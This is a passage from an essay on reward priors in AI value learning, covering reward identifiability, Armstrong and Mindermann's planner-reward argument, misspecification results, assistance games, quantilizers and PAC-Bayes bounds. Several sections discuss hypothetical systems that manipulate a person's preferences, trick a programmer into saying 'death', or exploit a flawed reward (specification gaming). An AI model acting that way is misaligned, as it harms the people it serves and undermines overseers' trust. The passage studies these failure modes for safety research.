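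A prior over rewards can also act as a reward term before any data arrive. If the robot gives a 50% probability to a vase penalty of 10 points and 50% to no penalty, and acts on the average, it behaves as if its designer had written a penalty of 5. Defenders of reward priors can reply that the 50% is provisional, because observations of people will correct it. Whether those observations do correct it depends on what the competing hypotheses predict.

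### Errors that no amount of data corrects

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds. For two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

When the two hypotheses predict different behaviour, data can correct even a very bad prior. Suppose the designer gave the vase penalty a probability of one in a million. Each time a person walks around the vase, the odds in favour of the penalty rise by a factor of about 3.7, so eleven such walks make it the more probable hypothesis.

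Suppose the vase stands on a rug in every room where the robot watches people. One hypothesis is that people mind breaking vases, and another is that they mind stepping on rugs, with a penalty of 10 points in either case. Both hypotheses predict the same walks with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how many walks the robot watches.

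The robot then enters a room where the rug lies across the slower route, worth 2, and a vase blocks the faster one, worth 3. A robot that acts on the average reward spares the vase only if it gives the vase hypothesis a probability above 55%. It therefore breaks the vase if its designer set the prior at 50% but not if the designer set it at 60%, even though it has seen the same billion walks in both cases.

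If two hypotheses predict the same data, the data cannot show which one is correct. The paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, by Ng and Russell (2000), already described the set of reward functions compatible with a given optimal policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This set is always large, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

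Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to every step of an endless task, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments can remove some of the rest. For example, a demonstration in a room with a vase on bare floor would soon separate the two hypotheses about the rug. But a robot is useful largely because it can work where nobody has demonstrated the task. Skalse and Abate proved that under all three standard models of how people choose, the ambiguity can be too great to guarantee good behaviour in a new environment, even if the model is correct and the data are unlimited.

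### Separating goals from mistakes

The rug example assumed that people usually choose the better route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a robot could learn without knowing how rational people are. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where the reward function $R$ contains the person's goals, and the planner $p$, which includes every bias and mistake, turns $R$ into behaviour. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

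Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe. Suppose the person always walks around the vase. She may care about the vase and reason well, or she may want it broken and reason so badly that she picks the wrong route every time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. Drawing on an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

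Learning theory has many results of this kind, and researchers usually avoid them by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable, a principle called Occam's razor. A common measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less probable.

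Armstrong and Mindermann show that this prior does not single out the true pair. They construct three degenerate pairs. In the first, the planner always outputs the observed policy and the reward is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing and walks around vases out of habit. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so her only goal is to do what she does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner from the second, and the two minus signs cancel.

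These degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. If the added instructions total $c$ bits, no compatible pair has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than the shortest program for a degenerate pair.

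Reversing both signs of the true pair gives another pair that fits the same behavior. If $(p, R)$ describes a sensible person who wants the vase intact, $(-p, -R)$ describes a perverse one who wants it broken, and the programs for the two pairs are almost equally long. A robot that accepted the second description would break the vase to help her.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Someone could design a language in which the true planner-reward pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code, but they would have to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that count running time, but the degenerate pairs still have low complexity under these measures if planners may read the reward's program. They also considered requiring the planner and reward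 to be about equally complex. This rule excludes the degenerate pairs, but a hybrid that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still pass.

The proofs establish a near tie, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so that a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answer. They argue for this but do not prove it. A realistic planner has to include biases in exact amounts. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of questions, which suggests that a decomposition needs information that behaviour alone does not contain. Nobody has yet found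 a simple procedure for inferring goals from behaviour, although philosophers and economists have long tried.

A good objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program for the person's policy may work by computing what the true planner does with the true reward. The shortest version of a degenerate pair needs that program, so it would contain the true pair plus some extra instructions, and the true pair would be shorter. If the difference were 10 bits, a simplicity prior would make the true pair about a thousand times more probable. The person's biases show that the true pair is long, but the policy includes all the biased behaviour and so may need an equally long program. The pair also carries more information than the policy, but that doesn't show that it is longer than the policy's shortest program, since the shortest program for producing something often carries more information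 than its output.

The conjecture's supporting arguments would also count against ordinary science. Physicists also explain events with a pair, laws and initial conditions. That pair has degenerate rivals too, such as an empty initial state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

This reply shows that the conjecture is unproven, but not that it is false. The shortest program for human behaviour may have no part that corresponds to a planner or a reward, since brains may not be built that way. But the near tie is worrying even without the conjecture. If the true pair is the shortest, the pair with both signs reversed may be only one or two bits longer. If these were the only two candidates, the robot would still give a probability of between a fifth and a third to the hypothesis that people want the opposite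 of what they actually want.

We may be able to observe more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds an excellent hand against Bob, although Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, either because she wants his money and expects to win, judging by her cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and expects to lose, judging by his confidence. The two reward functions are opposites here, and her action fits both. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head could tell which reward function she was following, but only if they knew what the algorithm's variables stood for.

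People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must have some way to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions because they define what counts as a reasonable goal and what counts as a mistake. In its most general form, the relocation objection is that even with complete knowledge of human behaviour, a designer would have to supply something that functions as a value judgement, and would do so through the prior.

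### How wrong can the model of people be?

In practice, designers choose a planner in advance, usually Boltzmann rationality. This amounts to giving a prior probability of 1 to one model of human choice that is certainly not exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in such a model a learner can tolerate with unlimited data.

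The answer depends strongly on the model. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, no error is safe. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it still infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as people take every action some of the time and the best actions most often. A person who usually chooses the best route but picks at random on one occasion in ten meets this condition. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about $\alpha$, which sets how reliably people choose the better action. The value of 1 in the vase example was therefore a fairly safe guess.

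None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, or in the transition probabilities, which describe what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2023) measured only whether two reward functions were equivalent, and they expected small errors in these quantities to do little harm. They tested this expectation in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

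The reason is a kind of ambiguity that is harmless until the discount rate changes. Give every situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate that the learner assumes. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting point. They don't affect behaviour, so no observation can reveal them. But if the person's real discount rate is $\gamma'$, the additions leave a remainder at every later step of

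$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.99 and the true rate is 0.98. Let $\Phi$ be 1,000 whenever the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. To the learner, the resulting reward function fits the data as well as the correct one, although at the true discount rate it gives the robot 10 points for every step it spends in a room with a broken vase. The data don't limit the size of $\Phi$, so only a prior that makes such reward functions improbable can exclude them. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would not be unusual.

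A similar argument applies to the transition probabilities. If the learner believes that an event never happens, it cannot learn the event's reward from any observation. If the event does happen, even rarely, an absurdly large reward for it can outweigh all other rewards.

The same paper has a theorem about small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from seeing only a limited number of choices. For any continuous model of human choice, including Boltzmann rationality, people with almost opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Suppose one person values the careful route 0.001 points above the shortcut, and another values it 0.001 points below. With $\alpha = 1$, the first takes it 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. In this example, though, each would lose only 0.001 points if mistaken for the other. The theorem is less alarming here than it sounds, because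 the distance doesn't measure how much is at stake. The result on discount rates is more serious, because the error there can equal or exceed the vase penalty.

These are all worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee. Skalse and Abate describe how a prior could restore it. Suppose there is at least a 95% probability that the true reward lies in some set of likely functions, the learner always picks from that set, and the model of human choice is robust within it. Then the inferred reward is close to the true one with at least 95% probability. The designer has to find a set small enough to exclude the bad pairs but large enough that it probably contains the true reward.

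It is unclear how often this can work. The forum post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises the 2023 paper, reports that prior knowledge about the reward changes the results very little. The paper by Skalse and Abate is less definite and says the negative results might not hold once the set of rewards is restricted. Its example is rather discouraging, however. If only one transition ever earns a reward, an error in the discount rate does no harm, but only because the discount rate then has no effect on which policies are best.

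Experiments give some reason to expect ordinary cases to be better than the worst case. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of human choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A designer may therefore reduce these errors by adding known human biases to the model, though this is not guaranteed.

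### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, and to hold back until they answer. This might make mistakes in the prior less dangerous, because the robot would defer to people while it still had something to learn. In the rug example, its uncertainty would justify asking about vases on bare floors. But the protection is temporary, because a question is useful to the robot only if the answer might change what it does. Once the robot can predict every answer people would give, it no longer has this reason to ask, even if it misinterprets those answers.

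Armstrong made this argument in a later forum post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. The post concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Armstrong thought this somewhat safer than passive observation, because people can object. But a capable enough system could work out in advance when they would object. The outcome would then depend on the assumptions that connect behaviour to preferences, which he called bridging assumptions.

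Armstrong's examples show how much these assumptions have to cover. A man who keeps going back to a restaurant for the hot pot and recommends it to friends probably likes it. But his visits are poor evidence of that if he owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the dish. In a harder case, a person who has never taken heroin would refuse it, but would ask for more after being given some. A system that assumes people always know their own reward function must find one that fits both responses, and may infer one that makes forcing the drug on the person a good plan. Banning all influence on preferences would be too strict, since it may be fine to persuade someone to try strawberries, which she dislikes now but would come to love. The system needs an assumption that distinguishes the strawberries from the heroin, and he argued that writing it down requires solving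 much of the original problem.

Uncertainty can even make matters worse. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that gives a small probability to the hypothesis that, if it manipulated a person, her new wishes would be her true ones. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 points under every hypothesis. Manipulating her is worth 9.95 by her present wishes, and 100 by the new ones, because the system can choose wishes that are easy to satisfy. At a probability of only 1%, the average value of manipulation is

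$$0.99 \times 9.95 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 10.85$$

which is more than 10. The designer's prior would have to make the hypothesis much less probable than 1% to prevent this.

Armstrong's post responded to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had defended assistance games against the narrower charge that a system might rig its own learning. For example, a system might make either cake or death, depending on which word its programmer says. If death is easier to make, the system might trick her into saying "death". Shah answered that a system playing the assistance game optimally would not gain by this. Its prior is 50–50 between her wanting cake and her wanting death. If it knows that its trick would make her say "death" whatever she wanted, the word is no evidence of what she wants, and the probabilities stay at 50–50.

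In the comments under *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Shah clarified that he was claiming safety only relative to a prior. He meant that an optimal player will not rig the learning process, as judged by the game's own prior. He agreed that the system may still do harm if the prior or the rule for updating it is bad. Armstrong accepted this but warned that some procedures only look like a prior with an update. For example, a system that starts at 50–50 and then believes whatever the programmer says can still gain by tricking her.

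Shah's distinction is useful because it separates a problem that Bayesian reasoning solves from one it leaves open. A designer who builds the assistance game correctly no longer has to worry that the system will corrupt its own evidence, but still has to decide what each observation is evidence of.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Every learner needs a prior. A robot that considered all possibilities equally likely could watch people avoid vases in a thousand rooms and still be unable to predict whether they would do so in the next. The No Free Lunch theorems formalize this by showing that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Even the preference for simple hypotheses is hard to justify from first principles. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory supports an equally efficient preference for the most complex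 ones. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) disputes this, but it defends algorithms that favour simplicity as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Defenders of this objection need to show that choosing a good prior is about as hard as writing a good reward, or that mistakes in a prior are about as harmful. The need to choose a prior is not a decisive objection by itself, because it would also rule out physics, medicine and ordinary judgements about other people. Writing a reward by hand involves the same choice, since a designer who writes a single reward function has in effect given it a probability of 1.

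The log-prior identity proves that the two specifications can have the same content, but a designer may still find one of them far easier to get right. In inverse reward design, for instance, the robot avoided lava that its designer had never thought of. Where observations distinguish the hypotheses, a prior is clearly better, because observations can correct it but can't change a fixed reward. A prior that was wrong by a factor of a million recovered after only eleven observations.

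The objection is much stronger where observations do not distinguish the hypotheses, and here the analogy with physics fails. If two physical theories predict the same results for every possible observation, an engineer can safely use either one to design a bridge. But two accounts of a person's goals can predict the same behavior for her entire life and still imply opposite actions for a robot. A wrong choice between them never produces a failed prediction, so the robot cannot detect the mistake from its data. Defenders of priors therefore have to show that designers have some other way to notice a bad prior, or some reliable source for a good one.

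## The reply that a prior is easier to check than a reward

Some people defend priors by arguing that mistakes in a prior are easier to find than mistakes in a reward, or do less damage. They accept that the designer still has to specify something, and they accept the identity that turns a log-prior into a reward term. They give three arguments. First, a designer can inspect a prior before optimisation starts, for example by running it and watching what it does. Second, a prior may only have to be safe, whereas a reward has to be right about what is best. Third, some guarantees in learning theory hold whatever the prior is.

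### Looking before optimising

The policy prior in the vase example is already a policy, so a designer can run it in a simulator before any training. It breaks the vase in about five of 500 runs. A designer who had never thought of vases would see the broken vase in those runs and could change the prior or add the missing term to the reward.

A reward produces no behaviour until something optimises it. The designer can use it to score sample runs, but a reward that looks fine on ordinary samples can still go wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three possible outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards, which mix acceptability with an irrelevant feature, are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and true acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88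 over the model's ordinary outputs, yet the output with the highest reward is the least acceptable of the three.

Suppose a program draws $N$ outputs from this model and keeps the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). With $N = 4$, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84, so the designer would conclude that the reward works. With $N = 100$, it falls to 0.47, because the third output appears in 87% of batches and is kept whenever it does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same problem with learned reward models, where the selected responses can differ a lot from typical ones and do poorly by the true reward as $N$ grows.

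The designer could have caught this fault early by sorting a few hundred samples by reward and reading the top ones. That works because the bad output is fairly common. If it appeared once in a million samples, she would almost certainly miss it after reading a thousand, whether she was checking the prior or the reward. She can also learn about the final policy by checking the prior only if something keeps the two close.

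### Prior predictive checks

A designer can't run a reward prior in the same way, because it is a belief about what people want. Bayesian statisticians test such beliefs with a prior predictive check. They draw parameters from the prior, use the likelihood to simulate data from those parameters, and check whether the data are plausible. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, recommend asking whether the prior could generate the type of data one expects.

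Suppose the delivery robot's designer needs a prior over $w$, the penalty that people attach to a broken vase. The careful route is worth 2 and the shortcut $3 - w$. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\alpha = 1$, a person takes the careful route with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w-1)}}$$

The designer has no idea how large $w$ is, so she picks a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, which seems neutral. She then simulates a few thousand people, each with a value of $w$ drawn from this prior. About 77% of them take the same route more than 95% of the time, and 42% break the vase that often. They don't resemble anyone she has met, so she tries a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Now about half of the simulated people take the careful route at least 95% of the time, and only 2% prefer the shortcut. She has found and corrected a bad prior without observing anyone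 or training anything.

This is a good argument for the defenders, because the designer only had to recognise strange behaviour, which is usually easier than knowing the right penalty.

She does have to check the whole prior at once. Gelman and colleagues warn that checking one parameter at a time can miss what the parameters imply together. Suppose the robot's prior covers 100 household objects, and the penalty for breaking each one is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each penalty's prior looks modest on its own. But about 90% of draws from the joint prior describe a person who would gain more than 2 points from seeing at least one of the objects broken.

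The same authors also make the main counterargument, that a prior can often be judged only together with the likelihood. The designer's wide prior failed its check because $\alpha$ was 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only 0.3% of the simulated people would be so rigid. The simulated people would still break the vase about half the time, but the fault that first showed the prior was bad would be gone, even though the prior was the same.

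Gelman and colleagues' main example is a survey of about 3,000 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior, which treats every size of difference as equally likely, gives a 99.2% chance that attractive parents really do have more daughters. But known differences in the sex ratio are tiny. The one between white and black Americans, for instance, is about half a point. With a prior that expects differences of around a tenth of a point, the best estimate drops from 8 points to 0.007. Gelman and colleagues add that the uniform prior would have worked well with the same sample size if real differences were around 5 points. So nobody could have judged that prior without knowing how much could be learned from the data.

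For reward priors, a prior predictive check therefore tests a prior over rewards together with a model of how people choose. If two such pairs produce the same simulated behaviour, they pass or fail together. The vase and rug hypotheses, for example, produce the same walks, so the check can't distinguish a 50% prior from a 60% one.

The designer could simulate the robot instead of the people. She would put the rug and the vase in different places, let the robot plan with its prior, and see whether it breaks the vase. This can expose the mistake, because her reaction to the broken vase is information that the walks never contained. But she has to think of a room in which the mistake shows up. The test also requires the robot to plan, so she is no longer checking the prior before anything is optimised. Whether checks like these catch the faults of real systems is an empirical question.

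### The quantilizer bound

An optimiser looks for the actions that the reward ranks highest, so the reward has to be right about extreme actions that the designer may never have seen. If the reward picks out good actions, the prior may only have to keep harm rare. Wendl and colleagues already relied on this division of labour with SOOPER's cautious policy.

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea a simple mathematical form, which she called a quantilizer. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy $\pi_0$ by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. With $q = 0.01$, a program could draw 10,000 actions from the base policy, keep the 100 with the highest reward, and choose one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that the base policy could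 be a model of what people would do.

The proof of the bound takes two steps. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. If $a$ lies entirely inside the top fraction, then $Q(a) = \pi_0(a)/q$, because the quantilizer scales a total probability of $q$ up to 1. If $a$ lies across the boundary, it gets less than this, and if it lies below, it gets nothing. So for every action,

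$$Q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost function $c$ measures, so the bound applies even to harms the designer has not thought of. It also holds if every harmful action gets a higher reward than every harmless one.

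If the base policy does something disastrous once in a million decisions, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in ten thousand, while a maximiser with the same reward might do so every time.

No other policy with the same guarantee has higher expected reward. The guarantee covers every cost that is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, so any policy that satisfies it can take each action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base policy does. Such a policy maximizes expected reward by taking the highest-ranked actions as often as that limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

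Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound, because an action can be chosen only if it appears among the $N$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its base probability. A KL penalty sets no such fixed limit. Rescaling the reward can undo the penalty's protection, but it doesn't affect a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking of actions.

### When the bound is too weak to help

The original delivery robot shows how much the bound depends on the base policy. Its prior takes the shortcut 1% of the time, and the reward, which ignores the vase, is highest for the shortcut. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ breaks the vase 2% of the time, and one with $q = 0.1$ breaks it 10% of the time. At $q = 0.01$, the top 1% consists entirely of the shortcut, so the robot breaks the vase on every delivery. For the bound to keep the risk low, harm must be much rarer than $q$ under the base policy, and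 somebody has to know that it is. To be 95% confident that a base policy causes disaster less than once in a million decisions, a designer needs to observe about three million decisions without one, and must be able to recognise a disaster.

The limit also applies to good actions. If a very good plan has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. A robot that never moves would be a very safe prior, but a quantilizer using that prior would never move either. "Safe, not good" therefore slightly understates what the prior needs, because it must also give a reasonable probability to actions worth choosing.

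Long sequences of actions cause a further problem. Suppose a robot puts down three boxes one after another, and the base policy leaves each in a doorway 10% of the time. One box there does no harm, but three block a fire exit. Under the base policy, this happens once in a thousand times. If the robot applies $q = 0.1$ to each box separately and the reward is slightly higher for the doorway, it leaves every box there. The harm becomes a thousand times more likely, because each step multiplies the probability by ten. The robot could instead quantilize over whole plans, which limits the increase to a factor of ten for the entire plan. But then it can improve little on the base policy in a long task. Even a factor of 100, spread evenly over 100 steps, allows each step to be only about 5% more likely than under the base policy. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle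 badly.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the assumption that costs are never negative. He divides true performance into the written reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part has a known upper bound, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the demonstrations gives any guarantee, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the base policy's average. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The person does no harm on balance, but a quantilizer that ranks actions by the written reward might keep only the harmful half.

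Carey also ran experiments on three games, each with a deliberately poor written reward. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In all three games, ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the written reward but badly on the real aim, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

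### Measuring how far to go, and not knowing which prior is safe

Taylor's bound leaves the designer to guess $q$. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, replace the guess with a measurement. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi$, and build a compromise between them:

$$\pi_b(a) \propto \min\big(\pi(a),\; b\,\pi_0(a)\big)$$

A small $b$ makes the compromise policy almost the same as the safe policy, and a large $b$ makes it almost the same as the optimised one. To choose $b$, Prinster and colleagues take recorded runs of the safe policy, each labelled for whether it broke a rule. They give a run more weight if the compromise policy would be more likely to take the same action, and use the weighted share of violations to estimate that policy's risk. They also add a term that treats the next run as the worst possible. The program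 starts from the safest $b$, raises it step by step, and stops before the estimate passes the user's risk limit. They prove that the expected loss is then at most the limit plus a small term that depends on how much a single recorded run can change the choice of $b$.

They tested the method on a synthetic stand-in for protein design, in which a small language model proposed sequences, some of them infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share soon passed 80%. The method kept that share under control, and risk limits above 0.6 produced slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit that allows 60% of proposals to fail is useful in a protein search but would not count as safe in a home.

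The safe policy can be any baseline whose risk the user accepts, and a user who knows little can set a loose limit. But the method controls only the violations that somebody labels, so it loses the best feature of the quantilizer bound. With 1,000 recorded runs, the worst-case term alone prevents it from certifying a risk below about one in a thousand. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it can fail if the mix of situations changes.

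A designer may have several candidate priors and not know which are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models on the assumption that at least $s$ are safe. The program picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. After $R$ rejections it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This bound, like the one for quantilizers, holds for every definition of "unsafe". Similarly, in pessimistic imitation, a learner asks for help when its models of a demonstrator disagree.

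Suppose two robot policies take the shortcut 1% of the time and a third, which someone has tampered with, always takes it. Picking a policy at random would break the vase 34% of the time. With $s = 2$ and $R = 5$, consensus sampling breaks it about 1.9% of the time and declines to act about 3% of the time. The designer doesn't need to know which policy is bad, but still has to choose the policies and decide how many to trust. If all the policies share a fault, the output has it too. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap so little that the program often declines to answer.

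### Guarantees that hold for any prior

A prior can also help in a guarantee without being true or safe. Learning theorists call results of this kind PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. Let $L(h)$ be the true failure rate of a policy $h$, and $\hat L(h)$ its failure rate in $n$ independent test runs. For one policy chosen before the tests, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

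$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This isn't enough if the designer tests many policies and keeps the best, because one of them may have done well by luck. The solution is to divide the allowed chance of error, $\delta$, among the policies in proportion to a prior $P$, so that each gets a share of $\delta P(h)$. The shares add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$ all policies satisfy the following at once:

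$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The proof requires only that the designer fix $P$ before testing and that its probabilities add up to 1, so $P$ doesn't have to be accurate. Full PAC-Bayes bounds extend this result to infinitely many policies and to policies picked at random. As Alquier explains, the term for the prior then becomes the KL divergence between the learned distribution and the prior.

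With 10,000 test runs and $\delta = 0.05$, a policy with a prior probability of one half has a true failure rate at most 1.4 percentage points above its measured one. If the same policy has a prior probability of one in a million, the margin is 2.9 points. A prior that is wrong by a factor of half a million therefore only doubles the margin, and the guarantee still holds. A prior probability of zero makes the margin infinite, so the prior's support matters here as well.

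The failure rate in these bounds, like SOOPER's cost function, counts only what the designer chose to measure, and the test runs must resemble the runs in which the robot will be used. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the basic inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. Researchers have extended the bounds to weaken these assumptions. For example, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) presents an algorithm that optimises such a bound during training and gradually moves the prior towards what the learner has found. Its stated aim is "deployment safety", meaning that a policy will also perform well on runs it has not seen. This protects against a policy that only seemed good in training, but not against a reward that was wrong from the start.

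If the hypotheses are reward functions instead of policies, a PAC-Bayes bound can certify how well each one predicts people's choices, but it can certify both the vase and rug hypotheses.

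## The reply that priors can be learned from data at scale

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for almost any prior, but they don't provide a good one. Other defenders of priors expect to learn a good one from data. People walk past vases in millions of living rooms, and each room holds some evidence of what people generally want. On this view, a program can estimate how much people mind a broken vase, so nobody has to write it down.

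### Estimating a prior from many homes

The standard tool is a hierarchical model, which treats the prior itself as something to learn. Suppose the penalty that people attach to a broken vase varies from home to home. Let $\theta_k$ be the penalty in home $k$, $\mu$ the average over all homes, and $\sigma$ the spread between homes. The robot watches the residents of home $k$ and forms an estimate $y_k$ of their penalty, with a typical error of $s$. The designer doesn't know $\mu$, so she puts a prior on that too, centred on a guess $m_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$:

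$$\mu \sim N(m_0, \tau^2), \qquad \theta_k \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad y_k \sim N(\theta_k, s^2)$$

The estimate from one home differs from $\mu$ partly because homes differ and partly because the robot makes errors, so its variance around $\mu$ is $\sigma^2 + s^2$. Each home therefore counts as a single noisy observation of the shared mean, as *Multi-Task Off-Policy Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2022) points out for a more general version of the model. After $K$ homes with an average estimate of $\bar y$, the best estimate of $\mu$ is

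$$\hat\mu = \lambda\, m_0 + (1 - \lambda)\,\bar y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2 + K\tau^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the designer's guess. Suppose she never thought about vases and guessed a penalty of 0 with $\tau = 5$, while the average penalty in the homes is 10. With $\sigma = 3$ and $s = 4$, $\lambda = 1/(1+K)$ after $K$ homes. The weight is 50% after one home, 10% after nine and 1% after 99, when the estimate is about 9.9. If she were more confident in her guess, with $\tau = 0.5$, it would take 9,900 homes to get the weight down to 1%.

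Empirical Bayes drops the guess. It estimates $\mu$ as $\bar y$ and $\sigma$ from how much the homes differ. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) applied the fully hierarchical approach to whole reward functions. It treated each task's reward as a draw from an unknown distribution and used demonstrations to update a prior over that distribution.

Learning the shared part also loses little reward. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (2021) studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees the reward it earns. The paper bounds the learner's regret, which is the reward it loses by not always picking the best action. For $m$ tasks, the part of the bound that comes from learning the individual tasks grows in proportion to $m$, while the part that comes from learning their shared mean grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. With 100 tasks, the part for the shared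 mean is a tenth as large per task as it would be with one.

The learned distribution is still only a prior for the next home. If the robot's first estimate there is 0, the model gives that estimate a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$, or 36%, and puts the penalty at 6.4. If the residents really don't care about vases, the robot has to watch them for longer to find out.

### Reward priors learned from other tasks

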